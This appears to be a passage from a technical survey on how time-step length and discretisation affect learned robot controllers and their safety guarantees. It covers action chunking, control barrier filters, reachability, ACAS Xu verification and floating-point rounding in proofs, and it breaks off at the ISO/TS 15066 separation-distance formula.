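Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a for one step in state s and following the policy afterwards. The controller picks the action with the highest estimate. With a shorter step, the choice of action has less effect on the return. Suppose steering away from the box earns one unit of reward per second more than steering towards it. The two Q-values then differ by 0.05 over a 50 ms step and by 0.001 over a 1 ms step. If the network's estimates are off by about 0.01, it will usually rank the two actions correctly at 50 ms but do little better than chance at 1 ms. As the step length approaches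 zero, Q(s, a) becomes the same for every action. One remedy is to learn the difference between Q(s, a) and the value of the state, divided by the step length. This ratio stays the same size as the step shrinks.

Park, Kim and Kim, in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, show that policy gradient methods, which shift the policy towards random actions that turn out well, have a related problem. For a run of D seconds, the variance of the estimated shift is at least

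D·c / (T·σ²),

where σ² is the smallest variance of the policy's random actions and c is a lower limit on the variance that the environment itself adds to the return. Halving the step doubles this minimum, so the learner needs more data to see which actions helped.

Short time steps also make exploration harder, because independent random actions tend to cancel out. If the hand moves left or right at 0.5 m/s and chooses its direction at random at each step, its typical distance from the start after one second is 0.5·√T metres, where T is the step length in seconds. This is 11 cm with 50 ms steps but only 1.6 cm with 1 ms steps, so a learner using the shorter steps is unlikely to discover a detour around a box.

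### Repeating an action until something changes

One response is to let the policy choose both an action and how long to repeat it, so the number of decisions no longer depends on the length of the time step. But earlier methods of this kind could not stop an action once it had begun, which Park and colleagues note could be catastrophic for a self-driving car.

In their alternative, Safe Action Repetition, the policy outputs an action and a radius d. The robot repeats the action for as long as the present state s satisfies

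Δ(s, s₀) ≤ d,

where s₀ is the state at the time of the decision and Δ measures the distance between the two. In the experiments Δ was the average difference per state variable, after rescaling the variables. A push from outside moves the state out of this region, and the policy chooses again at once.

Park and colleagues tested Safe Action Repetition on eight simulated control tasks with steps from 0.5 to 50 ms. Ordinary policy gradient methods did much worse with the shortest steps, but mostly kept their performance when combined with Safe Action Repetition. When random forces pushed the simulated robots, Safe Action Repetition also did better on most tasks than repeating actions for a chosen duration. A policy for balancing a pendulum learned to use small regions when the pendulum was moving fast and large ones when it was moving slowly.

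Training chooses the radius of this method's "safe region" to increase reward, and there is no proof that the robot can't hit something inside it, so the region is not a safe set in the sense used so far. The robot also has to measure its state at every short step, and an approaching person can stop the action only if the state includes the person's position. Park and colleagues add that their distance measure may not suit camera images, which most of the policies in the earlier sections use to perceive people.

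### What converges as the step shrinks

The cancelling of random actions hinders exploration but is useful in theory. A policy can't draw a random action at every instant of continuous time, because the resulting motion would not be mathematically well defined. In practice, it draws an action at each sample and holds it until the next. Jia, Ouyang and Zhang (2025), in *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved that as T shrinks, the motion approaches that of a system driven by the policy's average effect.

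The hand that moves left or right at random illustrates both rates that Jia and colleagues prove. Its average movement is zero. After one second, its mean squared distance from the start is 0.25·T, so halving the step halves this error. They prove the same first-order rate for the expected behaviour of much more general systems, provided that the functions describing those systems are smooth enough. The hand's typical distance from the start shrinks only with √T, so halving it takes a step one quarter as long. They prove this rate for individual runs, as long as the policy's actions do not affect the strength of the random disturbances.

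They also study estimators designed for continuous time and show that their policy gradient estimate has a bias proportional to T and a variance that stays bounded. The growing variance that Park and colleagues describe therefore comes from the usual estimator, and other estimators can avoid it.

Like the bounds on expected cost for grids and tokens, the first-order result does not rule out a collision in a few runs. The theorem also compares the sampled policy with its continuous version, which may itself be unsafe.

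### The best step in one experiment

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, measured how the step affects a learned controller that accounts for safety explicitly. They train a network to estimate whether a system can still avoid failure, or reach its goal without failing, under the worst disturbance within given limits. In the test task, two cars drive towards each other and have to pass a stranded vehicle, so one of them must give way early. A run succeeds only if both cars reach their goals within eight seconds without a collision. With 20,000 starting states for each step size, the results were:

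| Step | Steps in 8 seconds | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 s | 320 | 82.01% |
| 0.05 s | 160 | 99.71% |
| 0.075 s | 107 | 93.49% |
| 0.1 s | 80 | 96.31% |
| 0.125 s | 64 | 99.99% |
| 0.15 s | 53 | 99.98% |
| 0.3 s | 27 | 78.75% |

With long steps, the method's approximation of the cars' motion becomes inaccurate. Short steps cause two problems. The network learns backwards from the end of the eight seconds, so errors build up over more steps. The method also chooses each command by comparing the network's estimates after full force in one direction and in the other. After 0.025 seconds the two resulting states are almost the same, so a small error in the network can decide the choice, as in Q-learning.

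In this experiment, the finest time step in the table produced a more dangerous kind of error than the coarsest, which the success rates do not show. With steps of 0.025 seconds, the network rated essentially every starting state as safe, although 18% of the runs failed, while with steps of 0.3 seconds it rated every starting state as unsafe, although almost 79% succeeded.

Feng and colleagues report only one result for each step length. Steps of 0.075 seconds did worse than both the next shorter and the next longer steps, which suggests that chance in training accounts for some of the differences. On two simpler systems, a small car and an arm with two joints, only steps of 0.5 seconds did noticeably worse. The best step length therefore depends on the task and the training method, and the experiment doesn't show that 0.125 seconds is best for other robots.

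Feng and colleagues also address violations between steps. The program can simulate each step in smaller pieces and use the lowest safety margin it finds. But when the robot is already moving away from danger, the lowest margin is the one at the start of the step, whichever command it receives, so the commands tie. The researchers break such ties by comparing the estimates for the next state.

### Why chunks can help

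An action chunk stretches the time between observations much further. A policy that commits to 25 commands at a time seems to give up feedback, which engineers normally rely on to correct errors. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that it can nevertheless keep imitation errors small. Their theorem is a way round the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, in which feedback from a slightly wrong policy makes a stable system unstable. It has four conditions:

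- The robot is incrementally stable when it receives commands without feedback from the policy, with constants C and ρ.
- The policies have a Lipschitz constant of at most L.
- Each chunk is the sequence of commands that some policy would produce in some model of the robot, and that policy is incrementally stable in that model. The model doesn't have to be accurate, or to exist as a separate program.
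- The robot executes enough commands from each chunk before it looks again. The minimum is proportional to 1/log(1/ρ) and grows only with the logarithm of a polynomial in L and C.

In the theorem, the total error of a run is the sum of the squared deviations from the expert's states and actions, with each step counting for at most 1. This total is at most a constant times the squared imitation error on the expert's own runs. The constant depends on C, ρ and L but not on the number of steps, so errors do not compound as runs get longer.

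A simplified calculation shows why longer chunks help. Suppose the hand is a distance d from its intended state when a chunk of ℓ commands begins. Stability reduces this deviation to at most C·ρ^ℓ·d by the end of the chunk. But the policy has also seen the shifted state and planned slightly different commands. By the second and third conditions, the command at step k differs by at most L·C·ρ^(k−1)·d. Adding up the effects of these differences gives a remaining deviation of at most

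(C·ρ^ℓ + ℓ·L·C²·ρ^(ℓ−1))·d.

If the factor in brackets is below 1, old deviations shrink from chunk to chunk, and only each chunk's new imitation error is added. With C = L = 1, the factor is:

| Commands executed | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.61 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 3.16 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 4.26 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

In this calculation, a factor above 1 leaves open whether the deviation grows. With ρ = 0.5, three commands are enough to bring the factor below 1, which takes 0.15 seconds at 20 commands a second. With ρ = 0.9, it takes 35 commands, or 1.75 seconds. A robot that damps disturbances slowly may therefore need long chunks, which need the most clearance.

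The theorem's guarantee depends on how many commands the robot executes between predictions, so it does not cover a policy that predicts 50 commands but executes only one before predicting again.

### Chunks on the benchmarks

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues tested this prediction on a simulated task in which an arm hangs up a tool. Their expert was a trained policy that always took the same action in the same state, and the learner could observe the full state, so neither disagreement between demonstrators nor hidden information could explain a benefit from chunks. They trained networks on 100 of the expert's runs to predict chunks of different lengths, and varied how many commands the arm executed from each chunk. Executing slightly more commands greatly increased the success rate, while the length of the predicted chunk mattered much less.

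By contrast, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose policy commands joint torques directly, is not stable without feedback, and executing chunks ruined its performance. An arm with position targets is stable in the sense of the theorem because its servo keeps using the joint sensors to correct the joints while a chunk runs, even though the camera has no influence during that time.

For systems like the runner, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues add random disturbances during the demonstrations but record the action that the expert intended. On HalfCheetah, this did about as well as interactive methods such as DAgger, while recording the disturbed actions instead performed very badly. The learner also needs some undisturbed runs, because the disturbances move the recorded motion away from the expert's usual path. The researchers caution that random disturbances may be undesirable for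 highly dexterous robots.

The third condition is the hardest to verify. A developer can measure how quickly an arm settles, but ordinary training includes no check that a network's chunks correspond to a stable policy in some model. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that developers could enforce this correspondence during training, or that some network designs may make it more likely, and leave both ideas to later work.

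### When a person steps in

The theorem assumes that the next state is a fixed function of the present state and the action, so it doesn't account for unexpected events. If a person reaches for the same cup as the arm, the arm's stability doesn't help. The servo corrects deviations from the planned path, so it keeps the arm on that path even though the path is now wrong.

If the person appears just after an observation, they won't appear in the policy's input until the next one, and the policy then needs time to compute a new motion. The robot's reaction is therefore delayed by the time spent executing part of the chunk between observations, plus the latency, which is the time from an observation to the first command based on it.

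Measured latencies vary widely. Feng and colleagues drove a small physical car with a learned safety filter running on a separate laptop, and computation and wireless communication together took about 50 ms. The on-board version of GR00T 2 takes 124 ms for each prediction, before any delay from sensors and motors. For a robot moving at 1.5 m/s, the distance travelled before it reacts would be:

| Time between observations | With 50 ms latency | With 124 ms latency |
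|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 23 cm | 34 cm |
| 0.3 s | 53 cm | 64 cm |
| 0.5 s | 83 cm | 94 cm |
| 1 s | 158 cm | 169 cm |

The middle rows correspond to the 15 or 25 commands that π0.7 executes from each chunk. The top right entry is possible only if the robot can start a new prediction before the previous one finishes. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel a third of these distances.

The car in Feng and colleagues' test moved at up to 1.5 m/s, so it could travel 7.5 cm during a latency of 50 ms. They did not model this delay separately, but relied on the safety filter's training against disturbances to handle it along with other differences between simulation and reality. The car completed ten laps without a collision, while the same controller without the filter collided three times in its first lap. The track was empty and its walls did not move, so the test gives little evidence about safety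 around people. The car's laser scanner delivered only seven scans a second, and its position estimates drifted so badly at higher speeds that the test used an external motion-capture system.

### Replanning and real-time chunking

A robot can react sooner by executing fewer commands from each chunk. By the theorem, it should still execute enough of them to damp its errors, and how many that takes depends on how quickly the robot settles. A servo that damps deviations faster allows shorter chunks, but if it does so by being stiffer, it also presses harder against anything it touches.

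Frequent replanning also creates a problem at the boundary between chunks. If the robot waits for each prediction, it pauses for 124 ms every time. If it continues with the old chunk while the network computes the new one, the two may not fit together. For example, the old chunk may move the hand around the left side of a box while the new one, generated from different noise, moves it around the right, so the target jumps across when the robot switches chunks.

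Real-time chunking addresses this for diffusion and flow policies. At 50 commands a second, the robot executes about seven commands during a prediction that takes 124 ms. The program treats the next seven commands of the old chunk as fixed and has the policy generate a continuation that fits them, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. Later commands from the old chunk also influence the continuation, but less strongly the further ahead they are. The new chunk then usually continues on the side the robot has already chosen, and the arm doesn't have to pause.

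This makes the motion smoother and allows more frequent observations, but it doesn't shorten the latency. The seven fixed commands last 140 ms, during which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 21 cm. The preference for continuing the old motion can also be a disadvantage if a person has just blocked that side.

A separate program can monitor the scene while a chunk runs and interrupt the chunk when something comes too close. The policy keeps the benefit of long chunks in ordinary operation, and the reaction time depends on the monitor. Stopping doesn't require a new plan, so the monitor can be much simpler and faster than the policy. It must still detect the person and stop the robot in time. The clearance this requires can be calculated as before, using the monitor's period and latency instead of the chunk's.

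### Choosing when to look next

In self-triggered control, the controller decides at each sample how long to wait until the next one, instead of sampling at a fixed period. This reduces measurements and communication as well as decisions, whereas Safe Action Repetition still has to monitor the state throughout.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained policies that output both an action and a waiting time, chosen from eight multiples of a shortest interval. A safety check predicts a critical quantity q, such as the angle of a pendulum, at the next sample:

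q + τ·q̇ + ½·τ²·q̈,

where τ is the proposed waiting time, q̇ the rate at which q is changing, and q̈ its acceleration under the proposed action according to a linear model. If the result exceeds a limit, a simple backup controller takes over and the system samples again after the shortest interval.

The formal guarantee concerns the backup. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the balance point and positive everywhere else. Haroon and colleagues derive a condition under which the backup never increases this quantity from one sample to the next in the linear model, provided that the required force is within the motors' limits. They confirmed the condition numerically for three simulated systems. The table compares the average waiting times of the learned policies with those of a classical method, which waits as long as its prediction of the Lyapunov function allows:

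| System | Learned policy | Classical method |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.397 s | 0.202 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.212 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.080 s |

Sampling at a fixed period equal to the learned policy's average made all three systems unstable, and runs lasted 1.1 to 2.4 seconds on average. A small tilt of the pendulum grows by a factor of about 4.7 in 0.397 seconds. The learned policy samples more often when the pendulum is off balance than when it is nearly upright.

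Haroon and colleagues conclude that adaptive timing is what makes infrequent sampling safe. Their comparison only partly supports this, because the fixed-rate controller used settings calculated for continuous control. Settings recalculated for a period of 0.397 seconds might have kept the pendulum stable.

They also tested a drone in three dimensions, for which the guarantee fails at the shortest interval they chose. The learned policy still waited 0.302 seconds on average between updates without triggering the backup, while a fixed-rate controller that updated every 0.302 seconds crashed within two updates. This result is purely empirical and, like the others, comes from simulation.

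The safety check also predicts only the value at the end of the waiting time. If applied to position alone, it would accept the cart that goes out to 11.25 m and returns to 9 m, so a collision check would have to cover the whole interval. The linear model doesn't include people either. A robot that is balancing steadily might choose its longest waiting time just before someone steps in front of it, so the clearance required near people depends on the longest interval the controller may choose, not the average one.

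## Proving a learned controller safe

A safety proof has to cover every one of the infinitely many states in a continuous region, while a test run shows only what the controller does from one starting state. One way to cover them all with a finite computation is to divide the region into cells, so a policy that runs without a grid may still need one for its safety proof. Engineers do this calculation before the robot runs, so the cells don't affect how it moves, but they limit how large a system anyone can prove safe this way.

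### Grid points with a margin

Let h be positive inside the safe set and negative outside, as before, and let

m(x) = h(f(x, π(x)))

be the value of h one step after state x when the policy π chooses the action. If m(x) ≥ 0 at every state in the safe set, no step leads out of the set, so the system is still inside at every later sample.

A computer can evaluate m at only finitely many states, but a Lipschitz constant extends each result to the states nearby. Suppose m has Lipschitz constant 5 and is at least 0.1 at a grid point p. For every state x within 0.02 of p,

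m(x) ≥ m(p) − 5·‖x − p‖ ≥ 0.1 − 5 · 0.02 = 0.

If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, each grid point covers a cube 0.04 wide. Covering a cube with sides of length 1 then takes 25 cells per dimension:

| Dimensions | Cells | Time at a billion cells a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 390,625 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| 12 | 6 × 10^16 | 1.9 years |
| 14 | 3.7 × 10^19 | 1,180 years |

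This is the same exponential growth that makes planning on grids take so much computation. The proof needs even more cells with straight-line distance, because the corners of a cell are further from its centre than the sides are. In 12 dimensions it would need 87 cells per dimension, or about 2 × 10^23 in total.

The Lipschitz constant matters just as much, since doubling it multiplies the number of cells in 12 dimensions by 4,096. A policy that steers more sharply away from the dividing line in front of a pillar collides from fewer starting points, but its larger constant means a proof must check more cells. Developers also seldom know a network's exact constant. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes the usual upper bound, which is based on how much each layer's weights can enlarge a difference between two inputs. This bound is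 quick to compute but overestimates the network's sensitivity.

A program can save work by using larger cells where the margin is larger. For example, a grid point with m = 1 covers 0.2 in each direction. If m is only 0.05 at some point, the proof fails at that resolution. The controller may still be safe, so the program can divide the cell and try again. A completed proof holds for every state in the cube, provided that f describes the robot correctly. It applies only at the samples, so movement between them needs the extra clearance described in the previous section.

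### States from which a violation is still avoidable

The proof above needs a set of states within which the policy can keep the system. An acceptable state may not belong to such a set, because a violation may already be unavoidable. For example, the cart from the previous section is 9 m from the centre of its track, 1 m inside its limit, and moving outwards at 6 m/s. Even with full braking at 10 m/s², it travels another 1.8 m and stops 0.8 m outside the limit.

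Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, for every state, the smallest margin that the system will have from then on if the controller does its best against the worst disturbance within given limits. For the cart, this value V is −0.8 m although h is 1 m. The states with V ≥ 0 are those from which a controller can still avoid a violation. In discrete time, a program starts with V = h and repeats

V(x) ← min{ h(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) },

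where d is the disturbance. In continuous time, f gives the rate of change of the state, and V solves the equation

min{ h(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0,

with V = h at the end of the period considered. The first term keeps V from exceeding the present margin, and the second describes how V changes along the best trajectory.

A standard solver stores V at grid points and estimates its slope from neighbouring points. The result approaches the exact V as the grid gets finer, but a strict guarantee at any one resolution has to allow for the remaining numerical error. These solvers usually work only up to about five or six dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, a three-dimensional grid has a million points and a ten-dimensional grid has 10^20.

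A neural network can represent V without a grid. Training reduces the amount by which the network violates the equation at randomly chosen states and times. This works in more dimensions than a grid does, but a small average violation doesn't limit the error at any particular state. Such errors can matter, as with the network that rated nearly every starting state as safe in Feng and colleagues' two-car test.

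Developers can test the trained network statistically by drawing N random states from those it classifies as safe and simulating the controller from each. If a share p of these states leads to failure, the chance that all N runs succeed is (1 − p)^N. So if 10,000 runs all succeed, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at most 0.07%. The required number of runs doesn't depend on how many dimensions the state has.

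The statistical guarantee is weaker than the grid proof, which covers every state, because it allows up to 0.07% of states to fail and doesn't identify which. It also applies only to starting states drawn the same way as the test states, and to the disturbances used in the simulation. If a robot starts in narrow gaps more often than the random tests did, its failure rate can be much higher.

### Filtering the policy's commands

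Instead of proving that a network always chooses safe actions, one can correct its actions before they reach the motors. A control barrier function makes this possible by turning the safe set into a limit on each command. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, give the definition for systems whose state changes at the rate

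ẋ = a(x) + B(x)·u.

The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, some command u satisfies

∇h(x)·(a(x) + B(x)·u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h, so h can fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. If a controller is locally Lipschitz and satisfies the inequality everywhere in the set, a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

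A filter replaces the policy's proposed command with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. Suppose h is the distance from the hand to the box minus 5 mm, the command is the hand's speed towards the box, and α(h) = 2h per second. At h = 100 mm the filter allows up to 200 mm/s, and at h = 10 mm it allows up to 20 mm/s. Slower commands pass through unchanged. The policy can be any network, because the proof concerns only the filter.

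The theorem assumes that the filter corrects the command at every instant, but a digital controller corrects it only at intervals. Both α(h) = 2h and α(h) = 30h are safe in continuous time, but only the first is safe at 20 commands a second. With α(h) = 2h, the hand uses up at most a tenth of its remaining margin between commands, so h stays positive. With α(h) = 30h, the inequality allows the hand to approach the boundary at 300 mm/s when h = 10 mm. At that speed, it moves 15 mm before the next command and ends up 5 mm beyond the boundary.

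Finding h can also be difficult. If the command is an acceleration, it has no immediate effect on the distance to the box, so the distance alone can't serve as h. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) describes this using the constraint's relative degree, the number of times one has to differentiate it before the command appears. A limit on position has relative degree 1 for a robot that receives velocity commands and 2 for one that receives accelerations. For a hand that can brake at b, h can be the distance to the box minus the stopping distance v²/(2b). For a whole arm with limited motors, proving that some permitted command always satisfies the inequality can take as much computation as the grid proof.

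Solving for the nearest command takes time, so Mestres and colleagues train a network to approximate a smooth alternative to this filter. One network works for any robot with up to a given number of commands and constraints, whatever the dimension of the state. However, the approximation may violate the inequality at some states. A final layer can enforce the inequality, but the network's output may then no longer be smooth.

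Bouvier and colleagues build the protection into the policy by forcing the network to be affine (linear plus a constant) in a buffer region next to the unsafe states, and training it to push the robot away from those states. An affine function on a region with flat sides takes its largest value at a corner, so checking the corners covers the whole region without a grid. The check allows for how far the robot's dynamics depart from an affine function, which the method estimates from a simulator without knowing the equations. The proof covers one linear constraint of relative degree 1 in a deterministic system, and it holds only if the policy learns to push the robot back throughout the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated seven-joint arm.

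### A learned policy with a recovery plan

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small safe set around a resting state or steady motion instead of computing a large one in advance. A simple linear controller provably keeps the system inside this base set. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to bring the system into the set quickly. The reward is β^N, with β below 1, if the system arrives safely after N steps, and zero if it leaves the permitted region first.

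While the robot runs, the program simulates the backup policy from the current state for a fixed time. It changes the main policy's command as little as possible to satisfy a control barrier condition, which ensures that the backup policy can still recover. The backup policy needs no proof, because a poor one can only recover from fewer states, which restricts the robot more.

One test system was a simulated vehicle with three state variables that had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. The other was a simulated drone with ten, which had to follow a vertical loop without rising above 3 m. The top of the loop was at 3.5 m, so the drone could not follow it exactly. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and ran each result 1,000 times. For the drone they found:

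| Method | Runs without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Large penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Control barrier function designed by hand | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Recovery with a hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Recovery with a learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |

The hand-designed barrier function did badly partly because it could use only the drone's thrust, not its rotation, to stay below the ceiling. The large penalty gave almost the same safety record as the proven methods. Its worst violation was 4 mm, but there is no guarantee against a larger one in another run.

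When Yun and colleagues removed the correcting layer after training, every run violated the limit. When they added it only after training, every run was safe, but the drone followed the loop 41–45% less accurately. The guarantee therefore comes from the layer, and training with it mainly improves performance. For the vehicle, they also compared the learned recoverable set with one computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. With a longer recovery time, the learned set covered 98% of the computed set at the speed they examined.

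The theorem assumes that the equations of motion are exactly known and deterministic, and that the robot starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover. If the controller holds each action constant between samples (a zero-order hold), the basic guarantee covers only the sampling times. It extends to the time between them if the dynamics satisfy a Lipschitz condition and the controller samples fast enough. The program also checks the simulated recovery at a finite number of times. The method replaces a grid of states with a series of time points, whose number doesn't grow with the dimension of the state. The computing time for the slowest part of the simulation grows with the cube of that dimension, and a decision for the drone took 0.62 milliseconds. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware, with camera images or with uncertain dynamics.

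### ACAS Xu: a table becomes a network

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has been through most of these steps. It is designed for unmanned aircraft and gives one of five advisories: turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its designers treated the choice of advisory as a Markov decision process, as Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The state has seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory.

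Dynamic programming on a grid produced a table with a score for every advisory in every grid state. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid point and chooses the advisory with the highest score. The full table was hundreds of gigabytes. The designers removed points where the scores varied smoothly, which left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. Certified aircraft computers had too little memory even for this smaller table.

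Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores, which reduced the storage to 2.4 MB. The best two advisories often have nearly the same score, so a small error can reverse their order. They therefore penalised errors more heavily if these lowered the score of the best advisory or raised that of another. The network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% when trained with an ordinary squared error.

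In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's continuous scores, which smooth out irregularities caused by looking up the nearest grid point. This is evidence that discretisation worsened the table's performance. But a network can also introduce errors that the table didn't have, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder. Researchers are also still working on ways to compress the tables without networks, for instance in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026).

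### Checking one advisory

A prototype of the compressed system consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that can prove statements about a single output of such a network. A typical statement is that the network advises a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

Each neuron in these networks replaces a negative sum with zero. Once it is fixed which neurons are at zero, the network is a linear function, and checking the statement is a standard problem with linear inequalities. There are up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of neurons at zero, so the solver splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. The solver needs no grid, and a proof covers every real-valued input in the region. Its running time depends mainly on the network rather than the number of inputs. According to *The Fifth International Verification of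 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the 186 ACAS Xu problems in its collection originally took between seconds and days, and some did not finish.

Other tools estimate the probability that a network breaks such a rule. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on this probability for a given distribution of inputs. Neither kind of result shows whether the aircraft will collide, because that depends on how they move after the advisory and what the network advises next.

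### Checking the whole encounter

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) combined bounds on the network's outputs with a calculation of every way an encounter could develop. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe under limits on how the aircraft can move. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

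Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the prototype with all 45 networks. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an immediate response to each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their program rounds the state to a grid before it runs the network. It starts from all states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other and works backwards one second at a time. At each step it keeps the earlier states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are still out of range of each other, it has found an encounter in which the system fails to prevent a collision. If it runs out of earlier states, that collision can't happen.

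With a position grid of 500 feet, the collision states formed about 1.27 million groups. The program usually found a failure within a minute, and the same starting state also led to a collision when Bak and Tran ran the original network without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle given to the network jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder's direction had hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

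Random simulation rarely finds such cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged 0.07 collisions, so about 93% of batches would contain none. A statistical guarantee based on one of those batches would be correct, since such collisions are very rare among random encounters, but it would not reveal that the system itself can cause one.

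Bak and Tran could prove the controller safe if the aircraft it steered flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But they checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states would let the method cover the whole interval.

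The proof also applies only to the version of the network that rounds its inputs. An aircraft would have to round them the same way in flight, and the network would then behave like a large lookup table again. Discretisation makes the proof possible here because the program only has to run the network on a finite number of inputs, whatever the network's size or design.

Current methods for general controllers still handle only small systems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) computes a set that contains every state the system could reach at each time step and checks that none of these sets touches a forbidden region. In one benchmark, the system has four state variables, starts in a cube 0.1 wide and runs for 20 steps under a network with three layers of 100 neurons. The researchers converted the benchmarks from continuous to discrete time with Euler steps, which can underestimate a danger. For example,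 a deviation that grows at a rate equal to its own size increases by a factor of 2.7 in one second, but a one-second Euler step only doubles it. The proof covers the converted system, so applying it to the original requires a separate bound on the conversion error.

### The arithmetic on the robot's computer

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the robot's computer rounds after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders. Rounding the weights to 8 bits to save memory changes the network further, so a proof for the original weights doesn't automatically apply to the rounded network.

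Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a correct proof about the real-valued network might not hold for the network as it runs on a particular computer. All the verification tools they tested had this weakness.

The effect seems to be small for ordinary networks. Murray looked for pairs of nearly identical images that a tool had wrongly guaranteed would receive the same label. With 32-bit arithmetic, he found such pairs only for guarantees covering brightness changes of about 0.000002 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 16-bit arithmetic, he found them for changes as large as 0.009. At the much larger changes that developers normally test, he found no false guarantees for normally trained 32-bit networks. He tested classifiers, not robot controllers.

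Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the output and to require a correspondingly larger margin. A larger Lipschitz constant would not be enough, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. In the grid proof, suppose rounding changes m by at most 0.001. The program has to allow for this error once at the grid point and once at the state nearby, so each point covers a distance of

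(0.1 − 2 · 0.001)/5 = 0.0196

instead of 0.02. The proof then needs 26 cells per dimension instead of 25, which in 12 dimensions increases the total by 60%. Murray's check takes milliseconds per input and assumes that the computer follows the standard rounding rules. He verified the theory with a proof assistant, but not the program that carries out the check.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. Its numbers are evenly spaced, which makes the rounding error easier to bound in advance. Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 examples, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the examples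 and a wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

Bak and Tran's method largely avoids the problem, because it runs the actual network on every rounded input instead of reasoning about its arithmetic. For the proof to apply, the aircraft's computer must produce the same advisories as the computer used for the proof. Storing the advisories in a table would ensure this, but the table would take up the memory that the network was meant to save.

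## What discretisation adds to the risk from robots and vehicles

A robot with exact arithmetic can still hit someone because its camera failed to detect them, its brakes are worn, or it is carrying out the wrong task. Comparing these faults with discretisation requires a common unit. For robots that work near people, that unit can be the distance that safety standards require the robot to keep from them.

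### The protective separation distance

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, describes a method called speed and separation monitoring. The robot must stay at least the protective separation distance S_p from any person so that it can stop before touching them. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common arrangement with three zones. The robot runs at full speed while the person is far away, slows down as they come closer, and stops when they enter the innermost zone.

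With constant speeds up to the moment of braking, the distance is

S_p = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

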